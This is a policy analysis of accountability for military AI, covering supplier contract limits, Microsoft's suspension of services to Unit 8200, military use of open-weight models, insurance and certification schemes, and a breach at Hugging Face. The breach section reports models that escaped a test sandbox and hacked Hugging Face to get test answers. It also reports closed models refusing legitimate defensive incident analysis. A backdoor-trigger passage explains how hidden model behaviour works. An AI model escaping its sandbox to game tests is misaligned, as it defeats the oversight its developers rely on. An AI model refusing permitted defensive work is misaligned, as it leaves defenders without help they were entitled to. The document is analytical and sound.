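| OpenAI | Banned where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Congress, or the Pentagon by changing its policy |
| Google, as reported | Not intended for use without appropriate human oversight | Unclear, because the wording states an intention |
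| xAI | None beyond the law | Congress, or the Pentagon where its own rules set the limit |

### Who could enforce these terms?

Usually only the supplier can enforce its contract with the government. As with a licence, the victim of a breach must rely on other law, such as constitutional or surveillance law. To enforce the contract, the supplier would first have to discover the breach, which is unlikely if it cannot see the prompts. Anthropic's one documented question about a military operation arose in a conversation between one of its executives and another software company, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

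A supplier that did discover a breach would gain little by suing. The usual remedy in a contract claim against the federal government is money, and a supplier loses no money when an armed force misuses its model. State secrets could also prevent a court from resolving a dispute over classified targeting or surveillance. In General Dynamics v. United States (2011), a dispute between two companies and the Navy over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court decided that when this happens in a contract case, the court should generally leave both sides where they were.

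The supplier's main remedy is therefore to withdraw its model, which works only if the armed force cannot easily replace the supplier. The Pentagon had alternatives to Claude within a day. An armed force that dislikes every supplier's terms can also run an open-weight model itself.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's dispute with an Israeli intelligence unit shows what a supplier can do when it hosts the service. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, collected through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. The reports relied on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources at the company and in Israeli intelligence.

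Microsoft had not found this itself, although the data was on its computers. Earlier that year it had reviewed its work for the Israeli military and said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its products to harm people in Gaza. After the reports it opened a second review. Because it had promised customers privacy, it examined its own business records, including accounts, internal documents and messages, and did not read the stored data. These records supported parts of the reporting, such as the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

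On 25 September 2025, Microsoft announced that it had disabled certain storage and AI services for the unit because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, acknowledged that the journalists' sources had information the company could not access. Microsoft continued to provide the Israeli military with other services, including cybersecurity.

The unit lost some services because of the decision but probably kept the recordings. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft had taken about seven weeks to act, which gave the unit time to prepare. Still, Microsoft could switch the services off without the customer's cooperation, which Anthropic could not have done with Claude Gov.

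As the host, Microsoft could act, but it lacked the information it needed. A supplier could get more information by inspecting customers' data, but few armed forces would accept this, and hospitals and companies on the same cloud would have reason to worry too. A supplier could instead investigate warning signs it can see without reading content, such as an intelligence agency suddenly buying a vast amount of storage.

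### Should a company have this power?

The Pentagon has a strong democratic argument against supplier limits. Voters can remove a president or legislators who misuse military power, but they cannot remove Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. If every supplier had its own rules, soldiers would also have to remember which model they could use for which task. And a future company might impose limits that Anthropic's supporters would hate, such as refusing to help defend a particular ally.

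But declining to sell for a certain purpose is different from controlling an operation. The Pentagon could reject Anthropic's terms and buy elsewhere, and it did. The democratic argument also assumes that elected representatives have set clear rules and can see whether officials follow them. Pentagon officials can change or waive Directive 3000.09 themselves, though, and outsiders see few of the records, so a supplier may be one of the few parties outside the government that knows enough to object.

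Anthropic has a stronger case for its restriction on autonomous weapons than for its restriction on surveillance. A developer has tested its own model and knows how it fails, so its warning that the model is too unreliable to choose targets deserves weight. But the Pentagon can run its own tests, and the warning should lapse if the model becomes reliable enough. How much surveillance a democracy should permit is a political question on which a software company has no special expertise. But voters are least able to judge secret surveillance, because they may never learn of it.

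Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from using AI for either purpose, since the Pentagon could buy other models on looser terms. Anthropic's lawsuit made public the negotiations, the risk memorandum and the technical limits of a supplier's control, which the Pentagon would probably not have published otherwise. But few suppliers would risk billions of dollars for a similar result. Congress could do more by writing limits into law, because any-lawful-use clauses permit only what the law allows. A statute requiring human control over certain weapons would apply to both Grok and Claude, without any supplier having to refuse a contract.

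## What changes when an armed force uses open weights?

A developer that has published its model's weights can no longer stop an armed force from using the model by refusing a contract. The armed force can download the model, retrain it and run it on an isolated network without telling anyone. The developer sees none of the requests and cannot withdraw the model later. The armed force can also test the weights as thoroughly as it likes and keep one version for years, and it holds the only records of how it used the model.

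China, Russia and the US have shown interest in open models for military work. Most of the public evidence concerns plans and prototypes, which do not prove operational use.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper or patent | Someone designed or tried a method | Whether anyone built it for troops |
| Tender (a public request for bids) | An armed force wants to buy something | Whether it ever got it |
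| Contract award | A company agreed to supply it | Whether it arrived and works |
| Seller's claim of delivery | A customer has probably received it | How the customer uses it |
| Records from an operation | Forces used it | Which decisions it influenced |

### ChatBIT and Meta's exception

In the best-known case, six Chinese researchers published a paper in June 2024 describing ChatBIT, a tool they had built on Meta's Llama 2 13B, a model with 13 billion weights. Two of their three institutions belonged to the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The Japan Times (2024) reports that the researchers wanted the tool to process intelligence and provide reliable information for operational decisions.

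The researchers fine-tuned the model on 100,000 records of military conversations, according to The Decoder. Fine-tuning on this much data takes very little computing power. If each record were 500 tokens long, one pass through the data would need about 3.9 × 10^18 FLOP (6 × 13 billion weights × 50 million tokens). One modern chip performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would finish in under three hours.

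Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company called the PLA's use "unauthorised", as Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters. Meta could do little else about copies it did not control. The ChatBIT paper does not specify exactly what the model was for, and there is no public evidence that troops ever used it. The researchers themselves considered existing language models too likely to invent information to be used directly in intelligence work, according to Haver (2025) in *Artificial Eyes*, a report for the security company Recorded Future.

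A few days after the Reuters story, Meta announced that US national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Fortune (2024) remarked that Meta was now allowing roughly what the Chinese researchers had done without permission. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, argued that China's open models would become the world standard if America's did not. Meta would benefit if that standard were Llama. The exception also showed that the ban had restrained American contractors but had not stopped the Chinese researchers.

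### Chinese forces and DeepSeek

Chinese forces no longer need an American model. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, and by late May 2025 Haver had found more than 150 references to DeepSeek in the procurement records of the PLA and China's defence industry, though some refer to the same document. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reports dozens of separate documents over six months, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day.

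Later records name more models and more purposes. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) lists several from the House committees' November report on Chinese open-weight models:

- October 2024: Z.AI's GLM models, for a military office network where staff could adapt them.
- January 2026: servers that could run both Qwen and DeepSeek, for an "intelligent command information system".
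- May 2026: DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models, to develop software and AI agents on a network with no internet access. This was a request for comments, not yet a tender.
- July 2026: DeepSeek or Qwen, to help write medical records and assist clinical decisions.
- July 2026: DeepSeek, for a cyber range (a training ground for computer attacks), with support for "intelligent penetration".

These records are good evidence of what the PLA wants but weak evidence of what it has, and the committees did not identify a live operation in which it had used DeepSeek. Many purchases may be experiments. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024 and found that most had small budgets and short deadlines, often of three to six months. None was for a major weapon system. Some sought decision-support systems for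 targeting, which the PLA sees as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officers. That reason is worrying because officers who doubt their own judgement may be slow to overrule the system.

Evidence of actual use is scarcer. The software company TRS stated in its 2024 annual report that customers for its intelligence model included "multiple defense departments" and two military universities. TRS derived the model from a larger one it had built on DeepSeek. Haver considers it likely that TRS delivered the model but warns that sellers have reason to exaggerate. Cheung and Lau mention a senior engineer at a state aircraft institute who said his team was using DeepSeek for aeronautical research. His claim is fairly credible, but it concerns engineering rather than combat.

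Hardware is easier to verify than software. A Reuters investigation carried by The Jerusalem Post reported that in February 2025 the state arms company Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that uses DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. The unveiling does not show whether any military unit has the vehicle or what DeepSeek does in it. Reuters could not verify a claim from Xi'an Technological University that its DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. That is more than 200 a second, which leaves little time for a language model to reason about each one, so ordinary simulation software may have done most of the assessment.

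The PLA has used closed foreign AI models as well as open-weight ones. One of its institutes filed a patent application that relied on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* describes more recent reports involving OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies can at least look for suspicious accounts and close them.

### Z.AI and the PLA Cyberspace Force

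More seriously, an annex to the House report alleges that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force made several visits to the Beijing headquarters of Z.AI, which the committees call Zhipu. The committees believe this unit handles cyber espionage, signals intelligence and electronic warfare. They have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the unit and the company. In US intelligence reports, this phrase usually means that a judgement is plausible and credibly sourced but lacks strong corroboration.

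An armed force can download published weights without visiting the developer. A channel to the developer would matter for what publication doesn't provide, such as unreleased models, help from engineers, or knowledge of unrepaired software flaws. The latest visit was in August 2026, the month Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 and said its partners had found more than 2,000 flaws. The timing is suggestive, but the committees don't say what the visitors discussed.

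The annex in the House Homeland Security Committee's published version is less than a page long. A separate annex is classified, so the committees may have better evidence than they can show. The public cannot check the central claim, and the committees' chairmen also want to restrict Chinese models.

### Russia's reliance on foreign models

Russia depends on other countries' open models much more than China does. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that Russia adapts Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek for government and military applications rather than trying to build large models from scratch. Another CSIS paper, *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, calls the country's military AI "heavily reliant" on open weights. It also lists YOLO, a family of small models that are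 useful for drones because they find objects in images.

This is better evidence than a tender because it concerns work that developers are already doing. It still doesn't show that a particular model selected or guided a particular attack.

Civilian figures show how easily open weights reach a hostile country. Customers of the Russian company Yandex's AI platform used foreign open models for about 42% of the tokens they processed in the first half of 2026, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). OpenAI's gpt-oss accounted for 7.5% of the total, although OpenAI does not offer its own services in Russia. OpenAI cannot monitor those customers, though Yandex can. The Atlantic Council reports that a new Russian AI law lets "national" models contain foreign components under open licences.

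### American forces

In the US, the public evidence comes mostly from companies promoting their own products. When Meta announced its exception in November 2024, the contractor Scale AI introduced Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 that it had fine-tuned for tasks such as planning operations. In 2025 the start-up EdgeRunner AI fine-tuned the smaller gpt-oss model on about 1.6 million military records, so that soldiers could use it offline. EdgeRunner reported that its model roughly matched OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 on military tests that the company had designed itself.

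Both products exist, but their makers' announcements don't establish that combat units rely on them. The evidence for 2026 is no more specific. Marks (2026), a retired general who once commanded the Army's intelligence centre, writes in *there's a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems* that American defence leaders are working with several AI companies, including providers of open-weight models. He does not name any deployments.

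In 2024, CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* recommended that the Pentagon collect data on where its systems use open models. The recommendation was economic, but an investigator could use the same data to find out which systems share a faulty model.

### The military case for open weights

The first argument for using open weights is control. An armed force that holds the weights can adapt a model to secret data without giving that data to the developer, and can keep using the model even if the developer objects. It can also remove refusals that get in the way. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, says that the US models that refused to help Hugging Face respond to a break-in could not tell a defender from an attacker. A military security team could easily meet the same refusal.

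Marks adds that a closed supplier can change its model or restrict access overnight. This is a real risk with a hosted service, but a much smaller one with a copy on a classified network, such as Claude Gov. The remaining difference from open weights is that the Pentagon could not freely retrain Claude Gov or hand it to another company to maintain.

CSIS compares maintaining an AI model to maintaining aircraft. When the US Army chose a new assault aircraft, it turned down a bid that was $3.6 billion lower because the bidder's plans for a modular design were incomplete. The winner gave the Army full access to the technical data needed for repairs. With open weights, several companies could likewise compete to retrain and maintain a model, and the Pentagon could drop one of those companies without replacing the whole system.

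The third argument is that open weights let an armed force audit the model. Its testers can inspect the weights as freely as outside researchers can, and attack the model in ways a supplier might forbid, but they can still miss problems caused by undisclosed training data.

Some of those making this case have a financial interest in it. Meta benefits when contractors build on Llama, and Scale AI and EdgeRunner sell adapted models. CSIS accepts donations from defence and technology companies. The biography published with Marks's column lists no business ties. The arguments are reasonably sound regardless of who makes them, but they describe what an armed force could do with the weights, and one without enough experts would still depend on a contractor.

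An armed force that uses open weights would also depend on someone else to publish the next model. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to keep its most sensitive models at home. Foreign forces that built on Chinese weights could keep their old copies but might not get better ones. They may also have to start with a weaker model, because open models still trail the best closed ones.

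### Hidden flaws, lost safeguards and a shared model

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Someone who can tamper with the training data could teach a model to analyse reports normally, but to call any vehicle harmless if the report contains a particular phrase. Ordinary tests would almost certainly miss it. If the trigger is a sequence of five tokens and the model recognises 100,000 tokens, there are 10^25 possible triggers. Researchers can use the weights to look for a backdoor, but they have no reliable way to prove that a model has none. Closed models can have backdoors too, though an armed force can at least question and vet a supplier it has a contract with.

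Less deliberate flaws are probably more common. Haver points out that Chinese models trained to conform to Communist Party ideology could make the PLA's own intelligence less objective. Cheung and Lau cite a study by Chinese military researchers in which DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes gave unstable or high-risk tactical advice, including assigning targets too aggressively.

The freedom to remove safeguards makes such faults more dangerous. An armed force has good reason to retrain a model that refuses to discuss explosives. But the same retraining could also stop the model from objecting to a plan to bomb a hospital. The people doing the retraining might not notice, and nobody outside the armed force would be able to warn them.

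An enemy can also download the original model and search on its own computers for inputs that cause mistakes, such as a pattern on a lorry's roof that makes an image model overlook the lorry. Tricks that work on a base model often work on its derivatives, so retraining on secret data is only a partial defence. The enemy could also run the model on a given situation and prepare for the action it recommends. Some Chinese analysts worry about this kind of manipulation, and Cheung and Lau report that supporters of DeepSeek have proposed extra verification and watermark tracing in response.

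### The same tool on a closed model and on open weights

Suppose the US military uses a decision-support tool to rank possible targets. The tool mislabels a clinic as a communications post, an officer approves the strike, and patients die. In one version, the tool sends requests to a closed model that the supplier hosts on a secure government cloud. In the other, a contractor has fine-tuned an open-weight model, and the military runs it on its own servers.

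| Record | Who holds it with the hosted model? | Who holds it with open weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and answers | The military and, if the contract allows, the supplier | The military, if it keeps them |
| The exact model that ran | The supplier | The military and perhaps the contractor; anyone can get the original |
| Training changes and test results | The supplier, with copies of some tests at the Pentagon | The contractor and the military; the original developer has only its own tests |
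| Agreed limits on use | The military and the supplier | The military and the contractor; the original developer has only a public licence |
| Target data, damage estimate and approval | The military | The military |

The officer who approved the strike is identifiable whether the model is hosted or has open weights. If it is hosted, investigators also know which company built and ran it. The original developer of an open-weight model may not know that the tool built from it exists, but the contractor and the military cannot easily blame the developer for behaviour they introduced themselves.

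**Information.** In both versions, a superior officer or the Pentagon's inspector general can demand the military's records, and a congressional committee can subpoena them. With the hosted model, a committee or court can also seek records from the supplier, whose logs would make it harder for the military to lose or rewrite its own. But the logs would be classified, and the government can invoke state secrets to keep them out of court even when a private company holds them. The clinic's patients and their families could file a Freedom of Information Act request, but the act exempts properly classified records and does not cover a supplier's own files.

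The law of armed conflict sets the same standard whether an armed force gets a model from a supplier under contract or uses open weights. The supplier's contract may add limits, such as a ban on lethal use without human approval. A published model may come with a use policy, but the military may never have agreed to it, and many open licences have no such policy.

Military discipline and criminal law apply in the same way whether or not a model's weights are open. A host can suspend its service, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200, but the developer of an open model has no service to suspend, so only the state's own institutions can stop the military from using the tool again.

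Much of this difference comes from who runs the model. If the supplier installed its closed model on the military's own network and could not read the logs, as with Claude Gov, investigators would depend on the military almost as much as they do with open weights.

Open weights can make a strike easier to investigate. If the military has saved the modified weights, the settings and the original request, experts can run the tool again years later and see whether it still labels the clinic a communications post. They can also give the same request to the public base model to check whether the fault was there before the contractor changed anything. With a hosted model, they would need the supplier's help, and the supplier might have deleted the old version. But the military has to save its version before anyone asks for it, and a routine update could overwrite the evidence within weeks of the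 strike.

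## Can decentralised approaches to AI safety reach either case?

Nobody controls every copy of a published model, and armed forces run most of the checks on their own AI. Some people therefore want to decentralise safety work, which can mean two things. One is spreading oversight across many bodies, such as auditors, insurers, hubs and campaign groups. The other is spreading the technology itself, so that defenders have tools as good as the attackers'. A government could do one without the other, for example by banning open weights while asking several private auditors to inspect closed models.

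### Spreading oversight over many bodies

The main theory behind this idea comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she studied communities that had managed shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals for generations, without dividing them into private property or handing them to a central government. Around Valencia in Spain, for example, farmers take water in turn, notice if a neighbour takes too much, and bring disputes to a weekly court run by farmers. Ostrom called a system polycentric if it had many formally independent centres of decision-making.

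The best argument for a decentralised approach to AI safety is that independent reviewers catch faults that others miss. If five auditors each independently have an even chance of missing a fault in a model, the chance that all five miss it is about 3% (0.5^5). The benefit is smaller if they all use the same tests, because they will tend to miss the same faults.

More overseers can also make things worse if a developer needs only one of them to agree. Suppose 20 hubs each independently have a 90% chance of refusing to list a dangerous model. The chance that all 20 refuse is 12% (0.9^20), and a single hub is enough to distribute the weights. So it matters whether each body can stop a release or the developer can pick the most lenient one.

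The communities Ostrom studied also had advantages that users of open weights lack. Members knew who belonged to the group, could see what others were doing, and faced heavier penalties for repeat offences. Anyone can download a published model, and nobody sees what happens on a private machine. Ostrom also found that communities did better when governments recognised their right to make rules, so her work does not support leaving the state out.

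### Spreading the technology to defenders

The best-known version of this idea is defensive acceleration, or d/acc. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, describes it in *d/acc* (2025) as building technology that helps defence more than attack, without giving more power to central authorities. He imagines a pandemic in 2042. Filtered air has already slowed the virus, and it dies out once about 60% of people wear masks or stay at home when their pocket air testers detect the virus. He distrusts central control because central authorities can be the source of danger, and cites the World Health Organization's slowness to accept that Covid spreads through the air.

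In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) applies similar reasoning to model weights. If only a few companies have full access to the most powerful models, everyone else depends on a limited service, and those companies could become more powerful than governments. Criminals and spies could still steal the weights. Howard would rather give everyone access, since he believes most people want to create and protect. He would regulate harmful uses instead of development.

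In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University held the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness and AI safety. Participants argued in its proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François and colleagues, 2025), that published weights and shared tools let outsiders check models, fix problems locally and adapt safeguards to different cultures. They also acknowledged large gaps, such as too few multilingual safety tests and weak protection for AI agents against hidden instructions in the material they read.

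The main objection is that attack is often easier than defence. A company that repairs 99% of its 1,000 servers on the day someone discovers a flaw still has ten servers that an attacker can break into. Many defenders also fail to use the tools they have, as the missing software updates at South Korean financial firms showed.

The criticism Buterin finds most compelling is that there may be no time to build all these defences if AI that far surpasses humans is only a few years away. In that case, governments would also have to slow the dangerous work. He would start with legal liability. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would keep running only if three international bodies signed their approval every week. This is a large concession for a supporter of decentralisation, because those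 bodies would have a power that no government has today.

### Three mechanisms for open weights

Insurance and private certification spread oversight, while shared defence spreads the technology. They meet the four conditions of accountability to different degrees.

| Condition | Insurance | Private certification | Shared defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable party | The company that buys the policy | The developer that applies for a certificate | Not needed to stop an attack, but needed to punish one |
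| Information | Questionnaires, audits and scans of the customer's systems | Regular audits of the developer | The victim's own records |
| Standard | The terms of the policy | The certifier's safety standards | Criminal law |
| Consequence | A higher premium or a refused claim | Loss of the certificate and its benefits | The attack fails; anything more takes police and courts |

### Would insurers make releases safer?

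An insurer that has to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, has published arguments on both sides of whether this would work for AI. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) argues that it would, citing fire insurers that promoted brick houses in 18th-century Philadelphia and car insurers that paid for crash ratings and lobbied for airbags. Trout works for a start-up that insures AI, but did his research before joining it.

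Insurance can strengthen a developer's incentive to take precautions. Suppose a developer with $100 million in assets publishes a model that has a 1% chance of causing $5 billion in harm, for which it would be liable. The expected harm is $50 million, but the developer can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $1 million. A $5 million precaution that halves the risk would prevent $25 million in expected harm but save the developer only $500,000. An insurer that covered the full $5 billion would have to charge at least $50 million and could offer a discount of up to $25 million for taking the precaution.

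Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers would do this well, because insurers mostly failed to do so for cybersecurity. They had little data, since companies kept attacks secret. They relied on questionnaires that missed important details, and set most premiums by a customer's revenue or industry, so better security often didn't lower the price. Some also supplied lawyers who discouraged investigators from recording what had gone wrong, in case the records helped someone sue, which reduced liability but not harm.

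Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some basic requirements, such as a second login step. He also says insurers can estimate rare disasters fairly well when they know they are covering them. Nuclear insurers once estimated about one serious incident every 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right, while a government report had estimated one every 20,000.

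For open weights, Schwarcz and Wolff have the stronger argument. An insurer can inspect a developer's tests before release, but afterwards neither can see how people use the model. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that when a criminal uses AI to write malicious software, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, also accepts that insurers face extra difficulties with deliberate misuse and crime. Someone who removes a model's safeguards at home also has no reason to buy a policy.

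The developer may not need much insurance either, because it has good defences against claims over misuse by others. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state policy report, warns that insurance probably won't work without liability. So the private regulator depends on courts, and perhaps on parliaments. Trout's preferred option is a mutual, an insurer that AI companies would own together. If companies did not form one, he would have governments require cover for catastrophes.

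In practice, many insurers are avoiding covering AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. Specialist AI policies pay at most $25–50 million per customer, and OpenAI reportedly could get only about $300 million in cover. These sums are far too small to cover the disasters that Trout most wants insurers to prevent.

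Insurance may be more useful when it covers the potential targets of an attack. A bank's insurer can demand prompt software updates without knowing which model an attacker will use. Buterin would strengthen the incentive to secure equipment by making its owners liable if an AI takes it over and causes a catastrophe. South Korean bank customers already rely on a similar idea when they sue the bank that lost their data.

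### Certificates in return for protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting private bodies certify AI developers. A government commission would approve several competing certifiers. A developer could choose to join one, which would set safety standards and audit the developer every year. In return, victims could not sue a certified developer in tort for harm caused by other people misusing its models. The protection would not cover recklessness, gross negligence or deceit.

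Certifiers competing for customers could be tempted to lower their standards. Ball answers that the commission could close a negligent certifier, and every developer it had certified would then lose its protection. This would give careful developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers. But the penalty is so severe that a commission might hesitate to use it against a certifier with several large customers.

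Ball compares AI to the telephone network, where fraud victims cannot sue the phone company because a phone has too many possible uses for the company to be responsible for them all. He also considers lawsuits wasteful, since only about half the money paid out reaches victims. But the steps he lists do not include a compensation fund, so a victim who could not find the criminal might get nothing.

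This problem is worst with open weights, where the person who misused the model is often impossible to find. Ball also accepts that developers of open models often can't monitor use or guarantee that safeguards will stay in place. He says the solution is unclear, but suggests separate standards for open models. A certifier could check how dangerous a model becomes after fine-tuning, but the certificate would be weak evidence about derivatives that other people make later.

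AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises a more general objection. Private testing of electrical goods works because buyers are usually the people a product could hurt, so they want rigorous tests. With advanced AI, much of the danger falls on strangers. The customers of a model that is good at hacking may care very little about how well it was tested.

California tried a version of this idea in a bill, SB 813. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill and hoped to become a certifier itself, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The committee warned that immunity removes a reason to be careful and leaves injured people to bear losses they didn't cause. Business groups and consumer lawyers both opposed the bill.

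Legislators then weakened the protection in stages, as the versions of the bill collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026.

| Version of SB 813 | What a certificate or audit does for a developer in court |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeats claims for injury or property damage, except those for intentional misconduct |
| A later draft | Creates a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which the victim can try to disprove |
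| Final law | Counts as relevant evidence, but does not decide the case |

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how to select "independent verification organizations", but nobody has to hire one. Under this text, victims keep their right to sue, but developers have much less reason to volunteer for verification. A related law creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

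Other legislatures have moved towards audits without offering immunity. Illinois will require large developers to have independent audits. DLA Piper (2026) describes a federal draft bill that would also require large developers to use government-approved auditors. In these schemes, private bodies carry out the audits, but the law requires developers to take part. Some developers now want this. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a June essay in which Anthropic's chief executive called for compulsory testing and the power to block unsafe models.

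### Shared defence and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, Hugging Face discovered that an AI agent had broken into its internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agent reached some internal data and several credentials, but that there was no sign of tampering with the hub's public models. The company wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. The first models it tried, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of the work because it involved real attack commands.

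Hugging Face then ran Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and Hugging Face did not have to send stolen passwords or the attacker's data to another company. This is good evidence that open weights can help a defender, but closed providers could also help by giving verified defenders a version with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

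On 21 July, the American company OpenAI announced that its own models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to their tests (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). At least one of the models was unreleased. The harm happened during the developer's own tests, which is a problem for Howard's argument that developing a model cannot do harm and that only its use needs regulating.

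The breach also shows the limits of shared defence. GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face work out what the intruder had done, but five days before OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face still did not know which model was behind the breach. It found out after OpenAI disclosed that it had been running the models. If a criminal had run open weights on rented computers, there might have been no company to come forward. Hugging Face had also reported the breach to the police, who can demand records that victims cannot get on their own.

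Less than two weeks after the disclosure, more than 100 companies and organisations formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to share open security tools. HPE (2026) announced on 27 July that it was a founding member. Others include Microsoft, Amazon, CrowdStrike, Mozilla and Hugging Face. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists some members' contributions, such as a Microsoft tool that uses several models to find software flaws and an HPE-backed system for verifying the identity of AI agents.

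The alliance could make good defences cheaper, especially for companies that cannot build their own. But the announcement sets out no duties for members and no penalty for releasing a dangerous model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.AI are not among the founders, although the breach involved models from all three. NVIDIA, which sells the chips that run open models, also used the announcement to argue against broad restrictions on them. Attackers can use the same models as defenders. A few months later, the intruder in the South Korean bank breaches used GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that had helped Hugging Face.

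### Staff, investors and customers against military AI

The outside actors with the most influence over military AI are often connected to the supplier. Its employees can refuse to work, its investors can sell their shares and its customers can leave. The 2018 protest that ended Google's work on Project Maven involved a letter with about 4,000 signatures and roughly a dozen resignations. It changed Google's conduct for several years but did not change the Pentagon's.

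A later protest at Google failed to end even the company's own contract. In 2021, Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. In April 2024, Google employees who feared that the military would use these services occupied company offices in New York and California. Google dismissed about 50 people and kept the contract. Staff can pressure a company only while it fears losing them more than losing the customer.

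Selling shares has even less effect, because someone else buys them. In October 2024, the Norwegian investor Storebrand sold its roughly $24 million stake in Palantir, which builds the Maven Smart System, over concerns about the company's work for Israel. Palantir was then worth around $100 billion, so the stake was about 0.024 per cent of the company. Large shareholders who keep their shares can at least question management and vote.

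Customers have more influence over companies that sell to the public. When OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal in early 2026, many people switched to Anthropic's Claude, which became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. OpenAI tightened its wording on surveillance within days, though public criticism and staff concerns may have mattered as much as lost customers. A government is usually a much more important buyer, and its disapproval can also worry a supplier's other customers, as Anthropic found.

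### Journalists and campaign groups

The clearest success, though a partial one, was reporting that drew on evidence from insiders and led Microsoft to disable some services for Israel's Unit 8200. Microsoft employees had protested over its Israeli contracts for more than a year with less effect, and the company had dismissed several of them.

Journalists can also supply information that an armed force lacks or would rather not publish. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon first called the target a threat from Islamic State. The New York Times reconstructed the driver's day from security cameras and interviews, and within a week the Pentagon admitted its mistake. Reporters had established who did what, but only the armed forces could impose a penalty, and they punished nobody.

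The same is true so far of the Minab school strike, and the logs that could show whether AI proposed the target are classified. People who leak classified records risk prison. In 2021, an American court sentenced Daniel Hale, a former intelligence analyst, to 45 months for giving a reporter documents about drone strikes. Outside investigation therefore depends on laws that protect sources, give the public access to records and let courts hear claims. It is much less likely to work in China and Russia, where the state controls most of the press and the courts.

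### What the private security industry did

Private military and security companies faced a similar accountability problem after September 2007, when guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square, Baghdad. Switzerland then helped companies, governments and campaign groups write an international code of conduct, with rules on the use of force, the treatment of detainees and the vetting of staff. The first 58 companies signed it in 2010, and more than 700 had signed by 2013.

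Signing the code required almost nothing of companies. In 2013 its supporters set up the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) to check compliance, with companies, governments and civil society sharing seats on its board. Members had to pay fees and accept monitoring, and only about 135 companies joined initially. The association can suspend or expel members, but the sanctions it has published have mostly been for unpaid fees, missing reports or failure to get certified, not violence.

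Public buyers and the law gave companies the best reason to join. The US State Department made membership a condition of bidding for its main contract to guard diplomats, and the UN expects the armed security companies it hires to be members. Swiss law requires companies that provide security services abroad from Switzerland to sign the code. The Russian mercenary group Wagner, whose main customer did not ask for membership, never joined.

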